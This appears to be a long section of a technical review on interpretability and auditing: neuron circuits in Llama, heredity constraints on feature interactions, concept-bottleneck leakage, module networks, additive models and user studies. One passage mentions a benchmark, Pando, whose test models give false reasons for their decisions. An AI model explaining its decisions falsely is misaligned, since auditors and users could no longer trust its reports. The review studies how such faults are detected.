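There would be less reason to train sparse models if ordinary models already had small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Earlier comparisons often used MLP outputs, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation before this mixing made circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining size gap between neuron circuits and sparse autoencoder circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for a verb that agrees with its subject.

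They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state".

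These results weaken the case for sparse training as a way to find the important neurons, but they do much less to show which neurons interact. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reproduce just over 80% of the effect, whereas the circuit for quotation marks has nine. The tasks and models are very different, but only the second circuit is small enough for a person to read. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

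Drori's criticism may apply here too. A researcher commenting on Drori's post suspects, but has not checked, that switching off most of a large network makes it possible to choose remaining neurons whose errors happen to cancel out. The Dallas circuit experiments are better evidence in this respect, because they changed a few neurons while the rest of the model kept running.

### Where a heredity rule could act

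Nobody appears to have published a test of a heredity constraint on the internal features of a language model. Such a constraint could apply wherever the model combines features. The most obvious place is attention, where each head multiplies the information it copies from a token by the weight it gives that token.

The circuit for quotation marks shows what strong heredity would do there. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and an experimenter sets the detector D to on (+1) or off (−1) and the type T to double (+1) or single (−1), independently of each other. With the detector on, the head copies the type in full, so its output is +1 or −1. With the detector off, it averages over all 20 tokens, and the output shrinks to +0.05 or −0.05. These four results fit the equation

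output = 0.525T + 0.475DT

The type has a main effect, but the detector has none, because switching the detector on favors a double mark in half of the cases and a single mark in the other half. The circuit therefore satisfies weak heredity but violates strong heredity. Many attention heads probably resemble this circuit, since a feature that determines where a head attends doesn't have to favor any particular answer. Strong heredity could therefore block a basic and useful mechanism.

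The MLPs in a parity transformer are a more promising place to apply heredity constraints. Each MLP receives an explicit list of features, and training cannot rotate their directions, because the model computes them from fixed numbers. One could replace such an MLP with a sum of functions, each taking either a single feature or a pair that heredity allows. Earlier layers could still change what a feature means, and nobody knows how much capability the model would lose from the replacement.

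The router in a mixture-of-experts model also multiplies each expert's output by a weight. But an expert that handles both herbs and preprocessor directives would be a poor variable for a heredity rule, because its main effect would average over unrelated subjects.

The closest existing method is *PolySAE*, the autoencoder that multiplies features such as "star" and "coffee". It learns a vector uᵢ for each feature i. When it reconstructs a layer's activations, feature i alone contributes C₁uᵢ, and features i and j together contribute C₂(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ). C₁ and C₂ are matrices, and ∗ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, using only the first 64 or so entries. If C₁ maps only the zero vector to zero, a feature with no effect of its own must have uᵢ = 0, so it cannot interact with other features, which is strong heredity. But nearly every useful feature has some effect of its own, so the rule excludes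 very little. Koromilas and colleagues also fit PolySAE to the activations of an already trained model, so it does not restrict what the model computes.

Checking whether heredity holds in existing models would take much less compute than training new ones. Ma and colleagues have already fitted models with 16 single effects and 120 pair effects for each prompt. Adding the pair effects raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of feature combinations from 0.978 to 0.996, averaged over 18 settings. The gain was larger, from 0.59 to 0.78, when they used combinations of features to steer a model's answers to difficult exam questions. A researcher could use these fits to check whether the largest pair effects belong to features with large single effects.

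## Whether the constraints survive training

If a forbidden interaction would reduce a network's error, the task loss pushes the weights toward that interaction or toward something with the same effect. This **training pressure** is stronger the more the forbidden interactions would improve accuracy. The evidence on how well constraints withstand it comes from methods related to heredity: a penalty on all interactions, layers of labelled concepts, and modules with assigned functions.

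### A penalty on every interaction

Di Cecco calls the penalty that exchanges a variable between two data points the quadrilateral loss. Let x and x̃ be the two points. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the first point with the second one's value of variable i, and x̃⁽ⁱ⁾ for the second point with the first one's value. The interaction that involves variable i is then

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x̃⁽ⁱ⁾) + f(x̃)

For the two clinic patients who exchanged fever values, this gives 70 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 40. Q is zero for every variable and every pair of points if and only if the model is additive.

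The more familiar test for an interaction is a mixed second derivative, but it fails for networks of ReLU units. For example, a unit can compute AND by outputting x₁ + x₂ − 1 when this is positive and 0 otherwise. This function has two flat pieces, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the fold, and a penalty on them would have no effect. Between the points (1, 1) and (0, 0), however, Q is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

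Training minimizes the squared prediction error plus λ times the average of Q². Di Cecco tested this on 20,433 districts in California, using eight variables to predict the median house value (in units of $100,000). The network had one hidden layer of 64 units.

| λ | Squared error | Average Q² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.423 | 0.001 |
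| Strongest penalties | 0.470 | 0.0001 |

The lightest penalty removed 91% of the interaction, but the typical error rose only from about $60,900 to $61,500. For a rough estimate of how much the penalty would remove if the interaction were needed, suppose the variables were independent and fitting the data required some pairwise interaction. Keeping a share s of it would add (1 − s)² to the error and, with eight variables, λs² to the penalty, both in units of the interaction's variance. The total is lowest at s = 1/(1 + λ). With λ at 0.1, the network would keep 91% of the interaction, and Q² would fall by 17%. Most of the interaction that the penalty actually removed must therefore have contributed little to accuracy.

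Part of the reason may be that the exchange can put houses outside California. If a house in San Francisco and one in San Diego exchange latitudes, one lands in Nevada and the other in the Pacific Ocean. The California data include no houses in either place, so the model's predictions there can change without making it fit the data any worse.

A larger network with two hidden layers benefited more from interactions, and its error rose from 0.282 without a penalty to 0.328 at λ = 1. The penalty sometimes helped on small data sets. On a set of 1,599 red wines, it reduced error on new samples in all ten runs for every λ from 0.3 to 3, presumably because the network had been using interactions to fit noise.

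### Which interactions persisted

Since Q² has a separate value for each variable, Di Cecco could follow the interactions during training. The network first trained for 15 passes through the housing data without a penalty, which then increased gradually. These are five of the eight variables in one run:

| Variable | Q² before the penalty | Q² at the end | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.899 | 0.0007 | 1,342-fold |
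| Longitude | 0.870 | 0.0006 | 1,518-fold |
| Average bedrooms | 0.662 | 0.0007 | 1,006-fold |
| Median income | 0.090 | 0.0008 | 113-fold |
| Average occupancy | 0.011 | 0.0019 | 6-fold |

The occupancy interaction was the smallest at the start and the largest at the end. It drifted upward late in training, and there were brief spikes around passes 59 and 103, all while the penalty was in force. Di Cecco had expected latitude and longitude to resist the penalty longest, because location is the most important interaction in these data.

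There are two possible explanations, and they may both be right. One is that a few districts have extreme occupancy figures, and exchanges that involve them dominate the average. The other is that training keeps rebuilding the interaction between occupancy and income because that interaction reduces the error, whereas the network can replace the interaction between latitude and longitude with something nearly additive.

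Di Cecco tested whether an interaction's initial size predicts how much of it survives, using five random starts on each of four data sets. Over the twenty runs, the rank correlation between initial and final size averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. An earlier single run on each data set had suggested no relationship. Initial size therefore predicts survival weakly, and not reliably enough to use in any single run. An auditor can't tell from an unconstrained network which interactions a penalty would leave. The runs didn't track main effects, so we don't know whether those would predict survival any better.

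### Drifting weights, tuned penalties and jagged curves

Masks, which hold forbidden weights at zero, can fail because Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves each weight according to a running average of its past gradients. With Adam's usual settings, a weight can drift by about nine ordinary steps even if no new gradient reaches it (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9). When Di Cecco pruned a network and went on training it, the leftover averages pushed pruned weights away from zero. The network's departure from additivity grew from about 0.000001 to 0.03, while accuracy looked fine. Reapplying the masks after every step fixes this, and an auditor can check for the problem by reading the final weights.

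Training pressure can also act through the choice of λ, the penalty's weight. Di Cecco used an automatic search to pick the value that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. On five small data sets, it picked values between about 0.7 and 2.6. On the housing data, where interactions improve accuracy, it picked 0.06, which gave up much of the additivity the penalty was meant to produce. Di Cecco therefore recommends deciding how much interaction is acceptable before looking at accuracy.

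A third possibility is that the constraint holds but the complexity moves into the curves for individual features. An additive model can't single out San Francisco, but it can raise its predictions at the city's latitude and again at its longitude. With enough cities, both curves fill with bumps that reflect particular places more than any general effect of latitude or longitude. Di Cecco argues that exact additivity can make curves too jagged to read, with the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem as the extreme case, and notes that the designers of neural additive models introduced special units to fit sudden jumps. The housing experiment supports this possibility only weakly. The fitted curves for latitude and longitude had several peaks, but the most irregular curves came from the network with no penalty.

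### How labelled concepts come to carry other information

Training does not change the meaning of a named input such as house age, so an interaction can go unnoticed in only a few places in a model of named inputs. There are many more such places in a model of learned features. The best-studied example is the concept bottleneck model, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines as two functions in sequence. The first predicts labelled concepts from the input, such as "bone spurs" from an X-ray. The second predicts the outcome, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. One can train the two functions independently, one after the other, or jointly.

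An invented example shows how such a layer can defeat a heredity rule. Take the clinic where only matching symptoms matter, with a risk of 40% if fever and rash match and 20% if they differ. The concept layer has a node for fever that should be near 1 for patients with a fever and near 0 for the rest. The final layer may only add up one-variable functions, so it can't combine fever with rash. Training could still arrive at these values for the fever node:

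| | Symptoms match | Symptoms differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| No fever | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Rounded to 0 or 1, the node correctly shows whether each patient has a fever. But its exact value also encodes the forbidden interaction, so a zigzag curve that passes through 20% at 0.05, 40% at 0.15, 20% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95 gives the correct risk for every patient. The final layer still has one main effect and no interactions, as heredity requires. A doctor who confirmed a fever by setting the node to 0.95 would unknowingly also indicate that the symptoms match.

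Leakage can occur even if the concept layer is never trained on the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained the concept layer first, froze it, and trained a second network to predict from the two concept probabilities whether a digit was odd or even. Since the concepts were always false, the network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The probabilities reflect how much each image looks like a 4 or a 5, which provides considerable information about which digit it is.

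Freezing the concept layer before training the rest of the model therefore does not solve the problem, and two other early fixes also failed. The first added unlabelled nodes for whatever the concepts miss, but the labelled nodes still carried information about the missing concept. The second removed correlations between concepts, which leaves more complicated forms of dependence.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not reduce accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognizes men in photographs partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". An early test, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021), traced concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it.

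### When the final layer is too simple

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage as the extra information that a node carries about the outcome compared with the true concept:

leakage of concept i = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)) / H(y)

Here y is the outcome, cᵢ the true concept and ĉᵢ the node's value. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. If the outcome is whether the two symptoms match, true fever carries no information about it and the leaky fever node carries all of it, so the score is at its maximum of 1.

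Models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. Two of the researchers' models identified every concept and outcome correctly in a set of synthetic images. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should have changed nothing, one model stayed just as accurate. The other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below what a final layer trained on the true concepts could reach.

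Another of their experiments comes close to testing a constraint on interactions between learned features. The concepts were binary and the final layer was linear, so the layer could use main effects but no interactions. The researchers then added nonlinear terms to the tasks on three data sets, so that a linear layer could reach only 69% to 86% accuracy even when given the true concepts. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and training the concepts more strictly was generally not enough to offset it. Heredity forbids only some interactions, but leakage could also rise when a task needs one of them.

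Parisini and colleagues recommend training several final layers on the true concepts, from simple to flexible, before building the model. This check would also work for heredity. If a layer that obeys heredity does much worse than a flexible one, the constraint will create training pressure and probably leakage. If even the flexible layer does badly, the concepts are incomplete, and incomplete concepts raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

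Whether a structural restriction helps or hurts seems to depend on whether it suits the task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model with a fixed map of which concepts may influence one another and the outcome. The paper defines leakage as any accuracy above the best possible with the true concepts, and reports that the map reduces it. A map drawn by a subject expert can keep the connections the task needs. Choosing connections by the sizes of main effects, as heredity constraints do, is riskier because it may exclude some of them.

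### Remedies for leakage

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer. In the clinic example, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1, which removes the hidden signal. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage if their two parts are trained independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because in their tests even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one would expect.

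Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training rewards a node for containing its concept but not for excluding other information. They add a penalty that pulls each node toward one fixed value when a binary concept is present and another when it is absent. To measure leakage, they chose relevant facts outside the concept set and calculated what share of the uncertainty about those facts the nodes removed, beyond what the concepts explain.

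| Data set | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, simple objects | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, simple shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2, animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

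On the two sets of simple images, the penalty removed the leakage completely, and accuracy collapsed because the concepts don't contain the answer. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably see the lower accuracy as the honest result, because the earlier accuracy came from information that the labels didn't describe. On CIFAR-10, the penalty hardly reduced leakage. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5% but accuracy stayed at 100%, so the nodes must still have carried the answer in a form that the measurement missed.

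Results from 2026 are mixed. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a penalty on task leakage helped reduce it by 30%, and that leakage between concepts also fell. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles the concepts. If a model uses their meanings, shuffling should lower its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the 10% expected from guessing. The paper's own model shows no sign of leakage, but an older model that learns without human concept labels leaks strongly.

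A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.002, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, because it predicted the outcome directly from the image and didn't have to pass extra information through its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage, since the labelled concepts are rarely sufficient for the task. The alternative is to train the final layer with all the labelled concepts set to their true values, so that other nodes learn to supply only what is missing. On a bird data set with 22 labelled concepts, a model with 500 additional unlabelled nodes identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The model with the additional nodes predicted the concepts almost as accurately, and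 correcting them still improved its bird identifications. For a typical species, about four of this model's five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the model without leakage.

This is a good argument for a tool that experts use and correct, but it is less reassuring for an audit, because the 500 unlabelled nodes could hold what the auditor is looking for, such as the lender's combination of postcode and surname. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can carry spurious shortcuts but considers this a problem with neural networks in general.

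### Modules trained only on the final answer

The same thing happens to modules with assigned jobs. A neural module network answers a question by running a small program. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", one module finds the dogs, another keeps the black ones, and a third counts. The program seems to explain the answer, provided each module does the job it is named for.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* by marking in images which objects each module should select. They scored the modules, and the highest possible score was 0.89.

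| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module, with two further measures | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first version, trained only on final answers, was nearly as accurate as a network without modules (71.7%), but its modules mostly didn't perform their intended tasks. The counting module had access to the image, so it could count objects without relying on the other modules. In one case it correctly output three even though the module before it had assigned meaningless probabilities to most of the objects. Removing the counting module's access to the image made the other modules perform more of their intended tasks.

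The two further measures were to train some modules on their own tasks beforehand and to hide the rest of the sentence from each module. If a module that should find llamas had access to the whole sentence, it could learn to use the word "eating" and select only llamas that were eating. It would then select none if no llama was eating.

In a version for text, Subramanian and colleagues removed the modules that sort and compare, so the remaining modules had to do that work. For instance, the module meant to find every touchdown in a football report had to pick out the longest one. An operation the structure forbids can end up inside a module named for something else, just as a forbidden interaction can end up inside a concept.

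Modules can also fail to divide the work. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) trained about 20,000 small models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, with one module available per rule. A rule might be a particular weighted sum of two numbers. They looked for collapse, where some modules are hardly used and others cover several rules, and specialization, where each module handles one rule.

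Models in which the researchers assigned each module its rule usually performed best, so good solutions existed, but training on the final answer did not find them. Collapse and poor specialization persisted even when the choice of module could depend only on which rule applied. Both got worse as the number of rules grew, which is discouraging for a network with thousands of features. Di Cecco ran into a similar collapse when units competed for variables. One variable took over, and the units for median income, latitude and longitude died out. Limiting the number of units per variable solved the problem.

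Later work points the same way, both on the experts in gpt-oss-20b and on the modular networks that Golechha and colleagues trained.

### After the constraint is lifted

Developers often fine-tune a finished model (train it further for a new purpose), and they may not keep the original constraint. If they drop it, λ is zero and the best share of a useful interaction under the formula s = 1/(1 + λ) is 1, so further training should eventually restore the interaction in full. Training doesn't push useless interactions to grow in this way, but they may still grow, as they apparently did during the first 15 passes on the housing data.

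Subramanian and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They first trained two modules on their own tasks, using a different data set, and then trained the whole network on final answers. Faithfulness ended at 0.36, compared with 0.28 without the early training. When they also hid the rest of the sentence from each module, it was 0.47 with the early training and 0.33 without it. Accuracy did not fall in either case. Some of what the modules learned early therefore survived later training that no longer rewarded it, although these figures don't show how much was lost.

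A fairly simple, direct test for heredity would be to train a network under the constraint, remove the constraint, continue training, and compare the interactions it had forbidden with those in a network that was never constrained. Without such a result for the model being audited, an auditor should treat a fine-tuned version as a new model.

### What hard and soft constraints guarantee

| | Hard constraint | Soft constraint |
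|---|---|---|
| Forbidden interactions | Impossible for every input while the masks hold | Small on average over the data |
| How to verify it | Read the weights | Measure interactions on suitable data |
| Interactions that the task needs | Lost, or moved into other components | Partly kept |
| Leakage into learned features | Possible | Possible, though a separate penalty can reduce it |
| Fine-tuning | Holds if developers keep the masks | Weakens once the penalty is gone |

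It is hard to know how much interaction a soft constraint leaves without measuring it. At λ = 1, Di Cecco's penalty left 1.6% of the original interaction on the housing data but 26% on the wine data. Models with a soft constraint can be more accurate than exactly additive ones. On the housing data, the two-layer network with this penalty had an error of 0.328, while exactly additive networks had errors between 0.376 and 0.395. But an exactly additive model made of small decision trees reached 0.338, so most of that gap came from how well the networks fitted their curves, not from the hard constraint.

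A soft constraint also has an advantage when nobody knows the right structure in advance. Qian and colleagues found that a network trained with their noise-based penalty can still learn tasks that have no modular solution. However, the network must learn from data which inputs are irrelevant to which outputs, whereas with masks someone has to specify this before training.

For audits, the most serious weakness of a soft constraint is that an average can hide rare cases. Suppose again that the lender's postcode and surname features each occur in 1% of applications, independently, and that having both lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. An exchange between two random applicants reveals this effect only if they differ in both features, which happens about 0.04% of the time. The average Q² is then about 1, compared with a variance of 2,500 if credit scores have a standard deviation of 50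 points. An auditor who tried 1,000 random exchanges would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing the effect at all. Di Cecco describes an extension that tests a chosen pair of variables directly. It would expose the effect quickly, but only if the auditor already suspected that pair and had applicants with both features to test.

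## What auditors gain, from audits and user studies

A restriction on interactions is useful to auditors only if it helps them find more faults. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, by giving auditors two models that differ only in which interactions they allow. The nearest evidence comes from a hospital model whose graphs exposed a dangerous pattern, and from experiments in which some people could see a model's internal workings and others couldn't. Nearly all of this evidence concerns named inputs rather than learned features.

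### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another method, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was really in the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that relied on the pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed care.

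*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the project chose to use logistic regression on patients instead. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but someone could correct it by changing one weight. The researchers also knew how to repair the networks, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

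Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 of these patients. The model had one graph for each of 46 inputs and one heat map for each of ten pairs of inputs. The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed a lower risk, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

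An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one does not shift the average risk score. Deletion is only a partial repair because it treats asthma as harmless. Other inputs that often accompany asthma may also still carry part of the pattern.

The model was also accurate, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the version without pairs, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they were probably only slightly more accurate than this model.

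This case is good evidence that readable main effects can expose a fault, but weak evidence for restricting interactions, because the asthma pattern is a main effect. The ten pairs hardly improved accuracy, and the algorithm chose them from all 1,035 pairs without a heredity rule. Caruana and colleagues also knew about asthma before they started, and no second team audited a less readable model of the same data for comparison.

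Someone also had to know enough medicine to see that the graph was wrong for deciding on treatment. In his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana says the same model is good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict what happens under the usual care. It needs repair only before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

Reading every graph becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for hospital readmissions, with 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. They looked at only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. This is a sensible way to explain a decision, but an auditor using it would probably miss a fault that affects few patients.

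### One model, several descriptions

Even a short list of terms can mislead, because the split between main effects and interactions is arbitrary unless a further condition fixes it, as GAMI-Net's overlap penalty does. In the first version of the clinic, the risk is 10% with neither symptom, 20% with one and 70% with both. Both of these descriptions are correct:

- The risk starts at 10%. Each symptom adds 10 points, and having both adds another 40.
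- The risk starts at 10%. Each symptom adds 50 points, but having at least one subtracts 40.

An auditor would conclude from the first description that the symptoms reinforce each other, and from the second that they partly cancel out. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives similar examples and reports contradictions of this kind in models fitted to real data. Its remedy, **purification**, moves everything that a single variable can explain out of the interaction and into the main effects. The table shows the purification of the first description, assuming the four groups of patients are equally large.

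| Interaction, in percentage points | Neither | Rash only | Fever only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| After moving the averages for no fever (0) and fever (20) to the main effect of fever | 0 | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| After moving the averages for no rash (−10) and rash (10) to the main effect of rash | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |

The last step is to move the average of each main effect into the constant, which gives 30 + 15F + 15R + 10FR, the functional ANOVA from the beginning. The second description starts with an interaction of 0, −40, −40 and −40, and the same steps lead to the same equation.

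If the groups differ in size, the algorithm weights the averages by size and may have to repeat the steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that each repetition at least halves the amount left to move. Hu and colleagues purify their own tree-based model slightly differently. They fit an additive model to each interaction's output and move the fitted part into the main effects.

Auditors need to purify a model before they check it for heredity, because a lender could otherwise misrepresent part of an interaction as main effects.

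### Inputs that can stand in for one another

Purification gives a single description of a single model, but when inputs are correlated, quite different models can fit the data almost equally well. A review by Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, illustrates this with simulated data in which the outcome depends directly on three of seven inputs (X₁, X₅ and X₆). X₅ is the square of X₃ plus a little noise, so a model can use X₃ instead.

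| Inputs in the additive model | Error on new data |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| X₁, X₅ and X₆ | 0.528 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₆ | 0.539 |

Random noise in the outcome accounts for 0.5 of the error in every row, so accuracy hardly distinguishes the models. But an auditor would conclude from the last model that X₃ matters and X₅ does not.

The same problem occurs with questions of legal and moral weight, such as racial bias. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares three additive models trained on COMPAS, a data set about whether criminal defendants reoffend. The models were similarly accurate but differed in whether they showed racial bias in the data. A flat graph for race is therefore poor evidence that a model treats racial groups alike, because a correlated input such as postcode may carry the same information.

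A heredity constraint would not prevent this, since two main effects can replace each other without any interaction. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several models that predict about equally well. This seems the safest approach, but it gives an auditor several lists to check instead of one.

### Whether clear models help people catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on this question. In them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In most of the experiments, the model also used either two inputs or eight. Its predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

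People who saw a clear model with two inputs were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model's predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight inputs did.

The test closest to an audit used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. The table shows whether people corrected the price.

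| Experiment | Participants | Correction of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Worse with a clear model |
| 2. Prices reduced to a tenth | 750 | Worse with a clear model |
| 3. Participants first estimate the price without the model | 1,000 | No significant difference |
| 4. No warning | 397 | Worse with a clear model |
| 4. Warning that the apartment is unusual | 403 | No significant difference |

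Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because a short warning removed the disadvantage. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were also the worst at predicting what the model would do, which is a reason to prefer short lists.

The model essentially left out an interaction, since the value of another bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms. It made this mistake because it was restricted to main effects, and seeing those effects made people less likely to correct it.

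These results don't mean that auditors should avoid looking inside models. The participants were members of the public estimating prices, and they hadn't been asked to look for faults. An auditor can study a model for days before anyone uses it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied theirs while designing the experiment. They read the coefficients, noticed the high value the model gave a bathroom, and invented an apartment that would expose it. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model.

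In a study where people did look for a fault, an additive model helped them no more than a good explanation of a model's predictions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports how well online workers recognized a problem with missing values in the data. They were right 64.4% of the time with an additive model's graphs and 67.4% with SHAP, a method that divides any model's prediction among its inputs, but the difference was not significant. Both groups did better than people who saw only predictions.

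### What recent user studies add

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are small, and some measure opinions instead of faults found. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants used AI to find brief awakenings in sleep recordings. They rated their confidence at 9.1 with a transparent system and 7.8 with an opaque one, and also rated the transparent system's predictions easier to check (8.8 against 7.8). Such ratings are weak evidence that people check predictions better. In the first apartment experiment, people were also more confident in the clear model with two inputs, but that did not change how closely they followed it.

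Interactions seem to be the hardest part of a model to read. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that displays how several inputs act together. Its testers were all very experienced in machine learning, but they still found the display of interactions the most challenging part. This is a reason to limit the number of interactions, though not necessarily by heredity.

People can learn to read some models that contain interactions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model in which the graph for one input can change under different conditions. After a short introduction, 25 people ranging from novices to experts answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly. The questions tested whether they could read the model, so the score does not measure whether they would notice if it was wrong.

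Additional information can even lead people to support a bad model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 83 people saw a model's decisions about candidates for the bar exam. Some also saw details such as accuracy statistics, which led to unjustified support for the model and did not help them judge whether it discriminated.

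### Audits with planted faults

A stricter test is to plant faults in a model and count how many an auditor finds. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports such a test, in which the auditor was a language model that could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. The faults included eight reversed effects, two in each of four types of model. One of them reversed the effect of age on the risk of death.

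| Type of model | Reversed effects found in all three runs |
|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 2 of 2 |
| Boosted trees | 2 of 2 |
| Neural network | 2 of 2 |
| Logistic regression | 1 of 2 |

The auditor missed only one of the eight faults. It was in the simplest model, and the auditor missed it in every run. The miss reflects the fault more than the model, because this fault changed predictions less than any of the other seven. A conventional audit script found all eight.

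Queries alone were therefore enough to find most faults of this kind, even in a neural network. But a reversed effect is a fault in how the model uses one input, so an auditor can find it by changing one input at a time. That method would not find the lender's combination of postcode and surname. To show that restricting interactions helps, an experiment would need planted faults that appear only when two inputs occur together.

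*Pando* (2026) makes a related point about experiments that plant a decision rule in a model. If an auditor can learn the rule by questioning the model, looking inside it cannot add much, however readable its parts are. *Pando* therefore includes models that give false reasons for their decisions. A lender's model might likewise attribute a low score to income when the score actually depended on the applicant's postcode and surname.

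### A testable criterion for explainability

Auditors also need to know when they have explained enough of a model. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a criterion that someone else can check. They draw the model as a graph of calculations and divide it into parts. For each part, someone states what it does and gives evidence, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the part. The explanation has to meet two conditions:

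- **Structural coverage:** every part of the model has a verified explanation.
- **Compositional coverage:** so does every step at which parts combine.

The second condition is harder to meet. Merry and colleagues give the example of a regression with 10,000 inputs. Each coefficient is easy to explain, but a reader learns almost nothing from being told that the 10,000 effects add up. The model becomes explainable only if the inputs fall into meaningful groups. The same applies to the 4,950 pairs that strong heredity allows among 100 active features. An auditor could check every pair and still not understand how they work together.

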